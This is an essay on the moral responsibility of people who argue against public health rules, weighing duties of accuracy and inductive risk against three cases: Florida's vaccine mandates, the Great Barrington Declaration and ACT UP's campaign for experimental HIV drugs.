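The usual alternative to restricting a false claim is to answer it. If answering prevents as much harm, a restriction is hard to justify. *Counterspeech* (Cepollaro, Lepoutre and Simpson, 2023) surveys the evidence on whether it does. Repeating a falsehood to rebut it can make it more familiar, and familiar claims are easier to believe. Recent studies suggest that people often exaggerate this danger, but those studies mostly tested fact-checking in experiments. A rebuttal can also fail because the audience doesn't trust its source, which is likely when a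 health department answers people who think it is lying.

### A debate that endangers some of the people in it

Restricting these arguments also raises a democratic objection. A family whose child has been turned away from school would have much less reason to accept the outcome of the debate if the state had kept their arguments out of it than if their side had been heard and lost.

Matose (2023), in *The Anti-Vaxxer as a Moral Equal*, describes a paradox about how a democracy should treat views on vaccination that could lead to the deaths of people with weak immune systems. If it treats those views as legitimate options for policy, it fails to give these people the consideration it owes to free and equal members. But if it rules the views out, it excludes the people who hold them and any discussion of the harms that worry them. Matose thinks the paradox has no complete solution and that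 we should concentrate on protecting the most vulnerable.

The first half of the paradox is less severe because listening to a proposal is different from adopting it. A mother whose son has leukaemia has a stronger complaint against legislators who vote for repeal than against legislators who hear the case for it and vote no. Still, it must be awful for her to sit in a public meeting while her neighbours discuss how much inconvenience her son's life is worth.

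Proposals for restrictions can create the same paradox. A plan to close hospitals to routine patients during an epidemic endangers people with undiagnosed cancer, who are also members of the democracy. Hardly anyone would conclude that officials mustn't discuss the plan. So the risk that a policy could kill some of the people debating it can't be enough to keep it off the agenda. Giving priority to the most vulnerable won't always settle the vote either, because both sides may include vulnerable people.

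### What care does an advocate owe?

Even if the speaker has a right to make her case, she should make it carefully. Donohue's duties of sincerity and reasonable accuracy are a good start, but an advocate can satisfy both and still mislead people. Suppose the forecasters' best estimate is 20 deaths, but they think the number could be anywhere from 5 to 60. A supporter of repeal who says "it could be as few as five" and an opponent who says "it could be as many as sixty" are both telling the truth, but each should have given the whole range.

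Advocates should also mention the drawbacks of what they propose. Navin (2019) complains that major American physicians' organizations argue for ending nonmedical exemptions from vaccination on the narrow grounds that vaccines are good for children and that more children will get them. He says such arguments often neglect the foreseeable drawbacks of tightening the rules. Even if the physicians are right about the policy, they owe legislators an account of its drawbacks because they are asking legislators to trust their judgment.

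Experts have to be more careful than other people because their listeners usually can't check what they say. Unterreiner argues that a sincere speaker is still to blame for a harmful falsehood if she ought to have known better. An epidemiologist ought to know more about measles than a singer does, but a singer with ten million followers isn't excused, because his careless remark could do more damage than a careless lecture. A heart surgeon who talks about school closures raises a different problem, since people may trust him for knowledge he doesn't have.

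The philosopher of science Heather Douglas argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that how much evidence a scientist needs depends partly on what happens if she is wrong. Evidence never completely removes "inductive risk", the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one, so a scientist has to decide when she has enough. Douglas thinks scientists have the same duty as everyone else to consider the foreseeable results of their mistakes, and should therefore demand more evidence where a mistake would be worse.

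Suppose an advocate is deciding whether to tell legislators that repeal is safe. She could say so when it is false, or keep quiet when it is true. If the first mistake would be *r* times as bad as the second, and *p* is the probability that the claim is false, then speaking has an expected cost of *p* × *r* and keeping quiet has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Speaking is better only if *p* is less than 1/(1 + *r*):

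| How much worse it is to be wrong about safety | Highest acceptable chance of being wrong |
|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% |
| 9 times as bad | 10% |
| 99 times as bad | 1% |

(Unterreiner's standard of 99% certainty fits the same formula. It amounts to treating the restriction of a true claim as 99 times as bad as the toleration of a false one.)

People who disagree about the value of freedom will choose different values of *r*. A father who thinks the requirement is a grave injustice may therefore accept weaker evidence that repeal is safe than a paediatrician would, without either being dishonest. But Douglas insists that values may affect only how much evidence we demand, so the father may not treat his hope that repeal is safe as evidence that it is.

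Richard Jeffrey had objected to an earlier version of this argument in 1956. He thought scientists needn't accept or reject claims, since they can report probabilities and let others decide what to do. This is good advice for advocates, because saying "there is about a one in ten chance that children will die" instead of "repeal is safe" lets each legislator apply her own standard rather than the advocate's. But reporting probabilities doesn't remove the problem, because someone has to make judgments before there is any probability to report. In one of Douglas's examples, a study of whether dioxin causes cancer, pathologists who looked at the same slides of rat livers disagreed about how many showed tumours.

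### Three speakers who were wrong

Imagine three advocates who each raise the chance of repeal by one percentage point. All of them play down the danger, and the forecast of 20 deaths turns out to be right.

| | What she did beforehand | What she told the legislators |
|---|---|---|
| The careful speaker | Read the research available to her and consulted specialists who disagreed with her | Deaths were unlikely, though she could be wrong, and here was why |
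| The careless speaker | Read one article that suited her | Nobody would die |
| The dishonest speaker | Read the forecast of 20 deaths and believed it | Nobody would die |

Each of them added 0.2 expected deaths, and neither *Brandenburg* nor *Noerr* protects one more than another. If we looked only at results or legal rights, we would have to judge them alike, which would be absurd.

The careful speaker contributed to a disaster if her speech changed the outcome, but it is hard to say what she should have done instead. She may well feel terrible. Once she learns of the forecast, she has a new duty to tell the legislators that she was wrong. If she keeps giving the same speech, she becomes more like the dishonest speaker each time.

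The careless speaker is sincere, and Unterreiner is right that sincerity makes her less responsible but not blameless. She made a confident claim about whether children would die, when an afternoon's reading might have changed her mind. She would have been just as careless if the claim had been true. If she is also a doctor, her carelessness is worse, because the legislators had more reason to believe her.

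The dishonest speaker has the weakest defence. She can't say that the legislators decided for themselves, because she withheld information they needed to decide. She also can't say that she thought freedom was worth 20 deaths, even if she did, because she never gave anyone the chance to disagree.

The original speaker in the repeal example matches none of the three if she is open about the forecast. If she is to blame, it must be because the freedom of 50,000 families a year doesn't justify those deaths, and she and her critics can argue about that openly.

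The same table could be drawn up for people who argue for restrictions. A scientist who says that closing schools will save thousands of lives may have studied the question, repeated a headline, or known that the figure was invented. If she invented it because she thought the public needed to be frightened, she has deceived people just as the dishonest speaker did, however many lives she hoped to save.

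### Would blame silence useful dissent?

Blaming advocates for a policy's results could discourage people from speaking up. If everyone who argues against a rule can expect to be blamed for children's deaths afterwards, a conscientious scientist with doubts about the rule may keep them to herself, while someone who doesn't care about children or their own reputation will carry on as before. The debate could then be left to careless people. Mill worried about social disapproval as much as legal punishment, because he thought it could suppress an opinion as effectively as a law.

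Suppose ten scientists each challenge a different public health rule. Nine are mistaken, and the tenth has noticed that a rule is killing more people than it saves. Nobody can tell in advance which one is right. If we blame the nine for being wrong, the next ten may say nothing, and a harmful rule will stay in place. It would be different if legislators had repealed all ten rules on the scientists' word, since the nine mistaken repeals might have killed more people than the tenth saved. That risk gives scientists a reason to be careful, but it also gives legislators a reason to check what scientists tell them.

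The best way to reduce the danger is to blame people for how they argued, not for how things turned out, so that careful speakers would have little to fear. This is hard because people are bad at ignoring outcomes. In experiments published in 1988, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found that people rated the same decision as worse when it happened to turn out badly. An advocate who argued carefully may likewise look careless once the policy's results are known.

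Dissenters are also more exposed to blame than people who agree with the official view. A scientist who repeats the consensus without checking it is as careless as one who rejects it without checking, but if they turn out to be wrong, the dissenter has fewer people to share the blame with. Critics could correct for this by asking what each scientist had read and what doubts she had admitted before asking which side she was on.

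## What do actual campaigns against public health rules show?

In the repeal example, we know what the forecasters expected and how much the speaker changed the chance of repeal. Nobody knows either as exactly for a real campaign, but there are records of what people said, what experts predicted, what officials decided and what happened next.

This section compares Florida's attempt to end its school vaccination requirements, the Great Barrington Declaration against COVID-19 lockdowns, and the campaign for access to experimental HIV drugs.

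### Florida's school vaccination requirements

Florida requires vaccination against 11 diseases before a child can attend school or day care. In September 2025 the state's surgeon general, Joseph Ladapo, announced alongside Governor Ron DeSantis that Florida would work to end all these requirements. According to KFF Health News' *Efforts To End School Vaccine Mandates Hit a Wall in Florida*, Ladapo said every one of them "drips with disdain and slavery".

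Ladapo's argument was about freedom. WUSF's *Amid measles outbreak, workshop on ending Florida vaccine mandates draws national attention* (2025) reports that he didn't question the vaccines' safety or effectiveness, and said that families who wanted them could still get them. In this respect he resembles the speaker in the repeal example, but she has read a forecast of the deaths, whereas The New York Times' *In Floridas Panhandle a Hearing on School Vaccine Mandates Gets Heated* reports that Ladapo told CNN he had not analyzed the effects because the change was a matter of principle.

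The direction of the effect is easy to predict, at least for measles. Suppose each infected person would infect *R* others if nobody were immune. If a share *v* of people are immune and everyone mixes at random, each case leads to *R* × (1 − *v*) new ones. An outbreak shrinks when that number is below 1, so the share of people immune must be above 1 − 1/*R*. Epidemiologists usually put *R* for measles between 12 and 18, which gives a threshold of about 92% to 94%.

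Vaccination coverage has to be a little higher than this because the vaccine doesn't always work. Parkinson (2026), in *Measles Update*, gives the official estimate that two doses of the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine are 97% effective, and reports how coverage among American kindergartners has changed. If we treat every other child as unprotected, we get:

| School year | MMR coverage | Share immune | New cases per case if *R* = 12 | New cases per case if *R* = 18 |
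|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | 95.2% | 92.3% | 0.92 | 1.38 |
| 2025–26 | 92.4% | 89.6% | 1.24 | 1.87 |

A fall of 2.8 percentage points increases the number of unprotected children by about a third. At the lower value of *R*, it also causes outbreaks that would otherwise die out to grow.

Kindergartners are only part of the population, and people don't mix at random. Unvaccinated families often live near each other, so a state whose average is above the threshold can still have towns far below it. In *COVID's collateral damage*, Thakur, Zhou and colleagues (2022) simulated measles on a realistic social network of Virginia and found that cases grew exponentially once vaccination coverage fell below a certain point.

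Kiang, Bubar and Maldonado (2025), in *Modeling Reemergence of Vaccine-Eliminated Infectious Diseases Under Declining Vaccination in the US*, a study published in the medical journal JAMA, made longer-range predictions. They took each state's childhood vaccination rates from 2004 to 2023 and simulated 25 years in which infections kept arriving from abroad. These were their estimates for measles:

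| MMR vaccination | Measles cases over 25 years |
|---|---|
| 5% higher | About 5,800 |
| Unchanged | 851,300 |
| 10% lower | 11.1 million |

With vaccination rates unchanged, measles became endemic (circulating continuously within the country) in 83% of simulations, after an average of about 21 years. If all childhood vaccination fell by half, the four diseases in the model would kill almost 160,000 people, according to a summary in Scimex's *Low vaccination rates could help eliminated diseases return*.

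According to AJMC (2025), the model leaves out emergency vaccination drives and changes in people's behaviour during an outbreak, which probably makes the estimates too high. It also doesn't account for the tendency of unvaccinated people to mix with each other, which could make measles return sooner than predicted.

These measles predictions don't apply directly to the change that Florida's health department can make without the legislature. The Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2026) explains that state law itself requires vaccination against measles, mumps, rubella, polio, diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. The department controls only the requirements for hepatitis B, chickenpox, pneumococcal disease and *Haemophilus influenzae* type b (Hib), a bacterium that can cause meningitis. Kiang and colleagues did not model any of these four.

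Other people did make predictions. At a public workshop in December 2025, a doctor who had treated children with meningitis before the Hib vaccine existed said that dropping the requirement would cause "tremendous damage". Supporters of the requirements asked for studies of the effects, and a lawyer for the department said it would carry out any required study later.

The legislature refused to adopt the plan. A bill to let parents refuse vaccines on grounds of conscience failed in the regular session. When DeSantis's allies tried again in April 2026, the Republican speaker of the Florida House, Daniel Perez, wouldn't bring it to the floor, saying he was concerned about children attending school without vaccines that had worked for decades.

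The department went ahead with the part it controlled, and on 20 August 2026 Ladapo approved a proposed rule that would drop the four requirements. According to the Florida Department of Health's *Notice of Proposed Rule*, the agency had not prepared a statement of regulatory costs because it expected those costs to stay below $200,000 in the first year. Sexton (2026) reports in *Proposed school, daycare vaccine changes challenged in administrative court* that a group of doctors and other residents then challenged the rule, alleging that the administration had skipped required procedures and exceeded its authority. A judge will hear the case from 14 to 18 December, according to WUSF's *Hearing for physicians' challenge to end vaccine requirements set for Dec. 14-18* (2026). DeSantis leaves office on 5 January. Florida still has all 11 requirements 15 months after the announcement.

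Meanwhile, measles has come back across the country. CDC's *Ongoing Measles Transmission in the United States* (2026) gives 6,943 confirmed cases for the year up to 3 December, compared with 2,289 in all of 2025. The 2026 count is the highest annual number in 35 years. In November the regional office of the World Health Organization decided that the United States had lost its measles elimination status, because the virus had been spreading for at least 12 months. Federal officials count 12 deaths this year, while state health departments count at least 15. Parkinson notes that officials are still working on a common definition of a measles death. Nine of the 15 deaths were in Pennsylvania, where three deaths had prompted Senator Cassidy's accusation in September.

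Florida has not repealed its vaccine requirements, so a repeal cannot have caused any of these deaths. Even under the proposed rule, children would still need a measles vaccine to attend school unless they have an exemption. Vaccination coverage fell nationally while nearly every state kept its requirements.

The campaign may have done harm in another way, by persuading parents to claim exemptions. The Florida Senate's staff found that the share of kindergartners in Broward County with all their vaccinations fell from 90.7% in 2023–24 to 84.7% in 2025–26. But most of the 2025–26 kindergartners had started school in August 2025, before Ladapo's announcement, and in Collier County the share rose from 85.9% to 89.1%. Figures on religious exemptions would be more useful, but Senate staff asked the health department several times for the last two years' figures and didn't get them.

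We have better evidence about what rules do. In 2016 California stopped allowing parents to refuse school vaccinations for nonmedical reasons. Nyathi and colleagues (2019) estimated in *PLOS Medicine* that this raised MMR coverage by about 3.3 percentage points. Repealing a requirement might not lower coverage by the same amount, since many families would vaccinate anyway. But the increase in California was about as large as the whole national decline since 2019, so it's reasonable to expect a repeal of the measles requirement to matter.

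If Florida drops the four requirements, Ladapo's part will be unusually easy to trace. He argued for the change in public and then signed the proposal as head of the agency, so he can't say that another official heard his arguments and made the decision independently. For the other seven vaccines, he was only an advocate, and the legislature turned him down.

### The Great Barrington Declaration

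On 4 October 2020, professors Martin Kulldorff of Harvard, Sunetra Gupta of Oxford and Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford signed a short statement at a think tank in Great Barrington, Massachusetts. Bhattacharya became director of the US National Institutes of Health in 2025.

The Great Barrington Declaration argued that lockdowns were seriously damaging public health. It said that fewer children were getting routine vaccinations, fewer people were getting cancer screening, heart patients were doing worse, and mental health was deteriorating. It predicted that this would cause more deaths in later years, with the working class and the young carrying the heaviest burden. It called keeping students out of school "a grave injustice".

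Their alternative was "Focused Protection". They pointed out that COVID-19 was more than a thousand times as likely to kill the old and infirm as the young, and argued that people at low risk should therefore go back to normal life at once and build up immunity through infection. Society would protect everyone else until enough people were immune. For example, nursing homes could use staff who had already recovered from the virus, and retired people could have their groceries delivered.

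An important premise was that every population would eventually reach herd immunity. If most people will catch the virus anyway, lockdowns can only postpone infections, and they do serious harm in the meantime. The declaration mentioned that a vaccine could help, but said that keeping restrictions until one arrived would cause irreparable damage.

Critics replied within two weeks with the John Snow Memorandum, which Alwan and colleagues published in *The Lancet*. They called the herd immunity plan "a dangerous fallacy". They argued that nobody could isolate such a large part of the population, and that widespread infection among younger people would leave some of them with lasting illness and overwhelm hospitals. They also said there was no evidence that infection gave lasting immunity. They admitted that lockdowns had harmed people's health and livelihoods, but wanted to suppress the virus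 until vaccines arrived, which they expected within months.

It is unclear whether the declaration changed policy, though its authors had access to people in power. The day after signing it, they met the US health secretary, Alex Azar, and a week later White House officials cited it approvingly to reporters. But American states set most of the restrictions, and many tightened them that winter. In Britain, the health secretary, Matt Hancock, told Parliament that the declaration's two central claims were "emphatically false", and England began a second lockdown on 5 November.

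The timing also makes it hard to give the declaration much credit or blame. DeSantis lifted Florida's remaining restrictions on businesses on 25 September, nine days before the declaration existed. He had held a public discussion with Bhattacharya and Kulldorff the day before, so they may have influenced him in person. But Florida had been reopening in stages since May, and he may have invited them because he already agreed with them. Gupta was also among the scientists who spoke to Boris Johnson on 20 September, shortly before Johnson rejected his advisers' proposal for a brief lockdown. But Johnson heard from a supporter of tighter restrictions at the same meeting, and he had his own reasons to dislike lockdowns.

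The declaration's opponents had influence too. Four days after it appeared, Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health, wrote to colleagues that it came from "three fringe epidemiologists" and called for a "quick and devastating published take down". Collins was entitled to think they were wrong, but "fringe" was a poor description of professors at Harvard, Oxford and Stanford, and an official who controls research funding should be especially careful not to discourage dissent.

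Later research went against focused protection, the declaration's most practical point. *Critical weaknesses in shielding strategies for COVID-19* (Smith, Yates and Ashby, 2022) modelled the approach and found that hospitals would have been overwhelmed even if every vulnerable person had been perfectly protected. If the protection had been 20% less effective, deaths would have more than doubled. The model's results depend on how people would have behaved. But Sweden, which avoided strict lockdowns, struggled to protect its nursing homes, and an official commission concluded in December 2020 that the country had failed to protect its elderly.

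The Great Barrington Declaration was also unlucky, or too pessimistic, about vaccines. On 9 November 2020, five weeks after the declaration was signed, Pfizer announced that its vaccine worked. People who avoided infection that winter could then be vaccinated before they caught the virus, which made an infection much less likely to kill them. The official count of American deaths from COVID-19 rose from about 210,000 when the declaration appeared to 500,000 in late February 2021. Gupta, who co-wrote the declaration, had also been wrong in May 2020, when she said the epidemic was on its way out in Britain.

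On the harms of restrictions, the declaration holds up much better. Betthäuser and colleagues (2023) reviewed 42 studies from 15 countries in *Nature Human Behaviour* and found that pupils had lost about 35% of a normal school year's learning, with larger losses among poorer children. Routine vaccination did fall, as the declaration's authors had said. In fact, Thakur and colleagues undertook their measles simulation because they feared that the drop in MMR vaccination during lockdowns would bring measles back. (Some of the disruption came from fear of the virus, and would have happened without any lockdown.)

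Sweden's record also gives the declaration some support. Sweden relied mostly on voluntary measures and kept schools open for younger children. It did much worse than its Nordic neighbours in 2020, but its total excess mortality over the three years to 2022 was among the lowest in Europe. This suggests that some of the restrictions elsewhere weren't necessary, but it doesn't vindicate focused protection, since Swedes changed their behaviour a great deal and the government tightened its rules in the winter of 2020–21.

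The memorandum was wrong, or at least misleading, about immunity. A 2023 meta-analysis in *The Lancet* by the COVID-19 Forecasting Team found that a past infection still reduced the risk of severe disease by nearly 90% after 40 weeks. Protection against reinfection was much weaker once the Omicron variant appeared, at about 36% after the same period. So infection gave people useful protection, but it couldn't produce the lasting herd immunity that the declaration's plan depended on.

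Nobody has produced a credible count of deaths due to the declaration, and it is hard to see how anyone could, since we would have to know which restrictions officials would have adopted or kept without it. Even a good estimate of how many people the plan would have killed doesn't measure the deaths it caused, because the plan was never fully tried.

### ACT UP and experimental HIV drugs

In the 1980s AIDS activists objected to the restriction on untested medicines. Since 1962 American law had required companies to show that a drug was effective as well as safe before selling it. That usually took years, longer than most people with AIDS could expect to live. They had few legal ways to try an experimental drug outside a clinical trial, and trials often excluded women and people who injected drugs.

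The AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power (ACT UP) began in New York in March 1987. Its members wanted the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve drugs faster and to let dying people take promising ones while trials continued. On 11 October 1988, more than a thousand protesters surrounded the agency's headquarters in Maryland, and police arrested about 175 of them. The protesters argued that the rules were killing people. Flanigan later made a similar complaint about regulators who keep dying patients from drugs they want.

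Opponents predicted two kinds of harm. Some drugs would turn out to be useless or poisonous, as thalidomide had. And if patients could get a drug without joining a trial, too few might join for doctors ever to find out whether it worked. The second harm is easy to underestimate, because the victims would be future patients nobody could identify.

The FDA loosened its rules in several steps:

| Date | Change |
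|---|---|
| May 1987 | Doctors may give some experimental drugs to seriously ill patients outside trials |
| October 1988 | Faster testing and review for drugs against life-threatening illnesses |
| Autumn 1989 | Wide access to the HIV drug ddI while trials continue, under an approach called "parallel track" |
| December 1992 | "Accelerated approval" on the basis of laboratory measures that are likely to predict a benefit |

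ACT UP doesn't deserve all the credit for the 1987 and 1988 changes. The FDA published its proposal for the 1987 rule five days before the group's first demonstration. The Reagan administration also wanted less regulation for its own reasons, and Vice President George Bush, who led its deregulation task force, had asked for the 1988 changes before the protest in Maryland.

The evidence for parallel track is much stronger, with an unusually clear record from proposal to decision. ACT UP members developed the idea and argued for it in detail with government scientists. Anthony Fauci, who ran the government's AIDS research, endorsed it publicly in June 1989, and patients began to receive ddI within months. Steven Epstein's history *Impure Science* (1996) describes how activists taught themselves enough virology and statistics for researchers to take them seriously.

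More than 20,000 people got ddI before its approval in 1991. Enough people still enrolled in the trials to prevent the collapse that had been feared. In a trial with 2,467 participants, ddI slowed the disease better than AZT, the first approved HIV drug (Hammer et al., 1996, *New England Journal of Medicine*).

Activists also helped win approval in 1989 for ganciclovir, which treats an eye infection that was blinding people with AIDS. FDA advisers had rejected it two years earlier because nobody had run a proper controlled trial, although many doctors were already convinced it saved their patients' sight.

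The largest gains came later. In March 1996, the FDA approved two protease inhibitors, a powerful new class of HIV drugs, after reviewing them for 72 and 42 days. American deaths from HIV then fell from 31,130 in 1996 to 16,516 in 1997. If approving the drugs a month later had delayed that whole decline by a month, roughly 1,200 more people would have died. This is only a rough guide to the value of speed, because drug companies and government scientists did most of the work on the drugs, and nobody knows how slow the reviews would have been without the activists.

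The campaign also had downsides. Activists had pressed for access to dextran sulfate, which looked promising in the laboratory, but a 1989 study found that people who swallowed it absorbed hardly any. Anyone who relied on it had wasted money and hope, and may have lost time they could have spent on a better treatment. People also bought drugs from unofficial "buyers' clubs", and tests in 1992 showed that doses of one of these drugs varied wildly.

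ddI itself could cause fatal inflammation of the pancreas, and some of the people who took it outside trials died of this. In early 1990 newspapers reported a far higher death rate in the access programme than in the trials. That sounds damning, but the programme had taken people who were too sick for the trials, so many of them would have died soon anyway. Without a comparison group, nobody could say how many deaths the drug had caused or prevented. That was exactly the kind of ignorance the opponents had warned about.

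In 1990, after early trial results, the FDA extended the use of AZT to people with HIV who had no symptoms. In the larger Concorde trial, 1,749 such people in Europe either took AZT immediately or waited until they became ill. After three years, 92% of the first group and 94% of the second were alive. Yet those who took it immediately had higher counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. Taking AZT early had improved a laboratory measure without helping patients live longer, which is a serious problem for a system that approves drugs based on such measures.

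Some activists changed their minds about faster drug approval. In 1994 members of the Treatment Action Group, which had split from ACT UP, urged the FDA not to give accelerated approval to the first protease inhibitor without a large trial. Other activists were furious. Both sides included people with HIV, and they disagreed about whether patients would be harmed more by waiting for the drug or by taking it without knowing how well it worked.

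Accelerated approval now covers many diseases. Liu and colleagues (JAMA, 2024) examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval more than five years earlier, and found that only 43% had shown a benefit to survival or quality of life in later trials. Cancer patients in the 2010s weren't in ACT UP's position, since many of them had other treatments. Any account of what loosening the restrictions did should include these later uses of the rule, though it would be unfair to hold a person who was dying in 1988 responsible for every one of them.

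### How the campaigns differ

| | Florida | Great Barrington | ACT UP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could people foresee the harm? | The direction, but not the number of deaths | Yes, though much depended on when a vaccine would arrive | Some drugs would fail, but nobody knew which |
| Did the advocates change policy? | Not yet, though one of them signed the proposed rule | Little clear evidence | Yes, most clearly on parallel track |
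| How openly did they argue? | Open about values, but with no analysis of the effects | Named the harms of lockdown, but gave no estimate of deaths under their own plan | Open about wanting to take risks, sometimes overconfident about particular drugs |
| Who would bear the risk? | Mainly children | Mainly the old and the sick | Mainly patients who chose the drugs, but also future patients |

The last row best explains why people tend to admire ACT UP more than the other two. A man who demanded ddI was usually accepting a risk to his own life. A baby who catches Hib from another child hasn't agreed to any risk, and neither had a nursing home resident whose carer caught COVID-19 in a reopened bar. The children who lost months of school hadn't agreed to that either, so supporters of lockdowns can't claim this advantage.

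Having something at stake doesn't make a person right, though. Desperate people have a strong motive to believe in a drug, as dextran sulfate showed. The professors who opposed lockdowns could have been right even if they personally risked very little.

The honesty of the three campaigns is hard to compare. None of the groups hid what it wanted, but all of them left gaps in what they told people, and the gaps suited their case. Ladapo had no estimate of the illness that would follow, and the Great Barrington Declaration did not explain in any detail how to protect an old woman who lives with her grandchildren. In both cases experts were asking officials to trust their judgment, so they owed people a fuller explanation than an ordinary campaigner would. ACT UP's members started with less expertise, but the best of them studied the evidence and changed their demands when it changed.

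We should also be careful about drawing general lessons from three campaigns. People remember ACT UP partly because effective drugs eventually arrived. If every HIV drug of the 1990s had failed, the same protests might now look like a tragic mistake, even though the activists would have known just as much in 1988. Campaigns that persuaded nobody mostly go unstudied, and they may be the most common kind.

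### What the record can't show about one speaker

Even when a campaign plainly mattered, one person's part in it is very hard to isolate. More than a thousand people went to the FDA in October 1988. If one of them had stayed home, there is no reason to think any drug would have arrived later. The few who negotiated over parallel track probably mattered more, but someone else might have proposed the same idea a few months later. Opponents of vaccination requirements are similarly easy to replace. KFF Health News reports that the Associated Press counted at least 350 anti-vaccine bills in state legislatures in 2025.

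Politicians' own accounts don't establish what persuaded them. A governor may say that he followed the scientists if his decision was unpopular, or that it was his own idea if it turned out well. He may also not know which conversation persuaded him.

The record is also a poor guide to what speakers privately believed, unless they left letters or other documents. Collins's email became public, but most people's doubts stay private. We can check whether a speaker's claim fitted the evidence available when she made it. If it didn't, we often can't tell whether she was lying, careless or convinced she was right.

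It would also be hard to trace a particular death to a campaign. Suppose Florida's rule takes effect and an unvaccinated child dies of Hib meningitis in 2028. Doctors can identify the bacterium, and an investigator can ask her parents whether they would have complied with the old requirement. Their answer may be unreliable, because they could mistakenly say yes or could say no because the truth is too painful to admit. If she caught the infection from another family's child, the investigator may never find that family, let alone learn whose speech, if anyone's, they had listened to.
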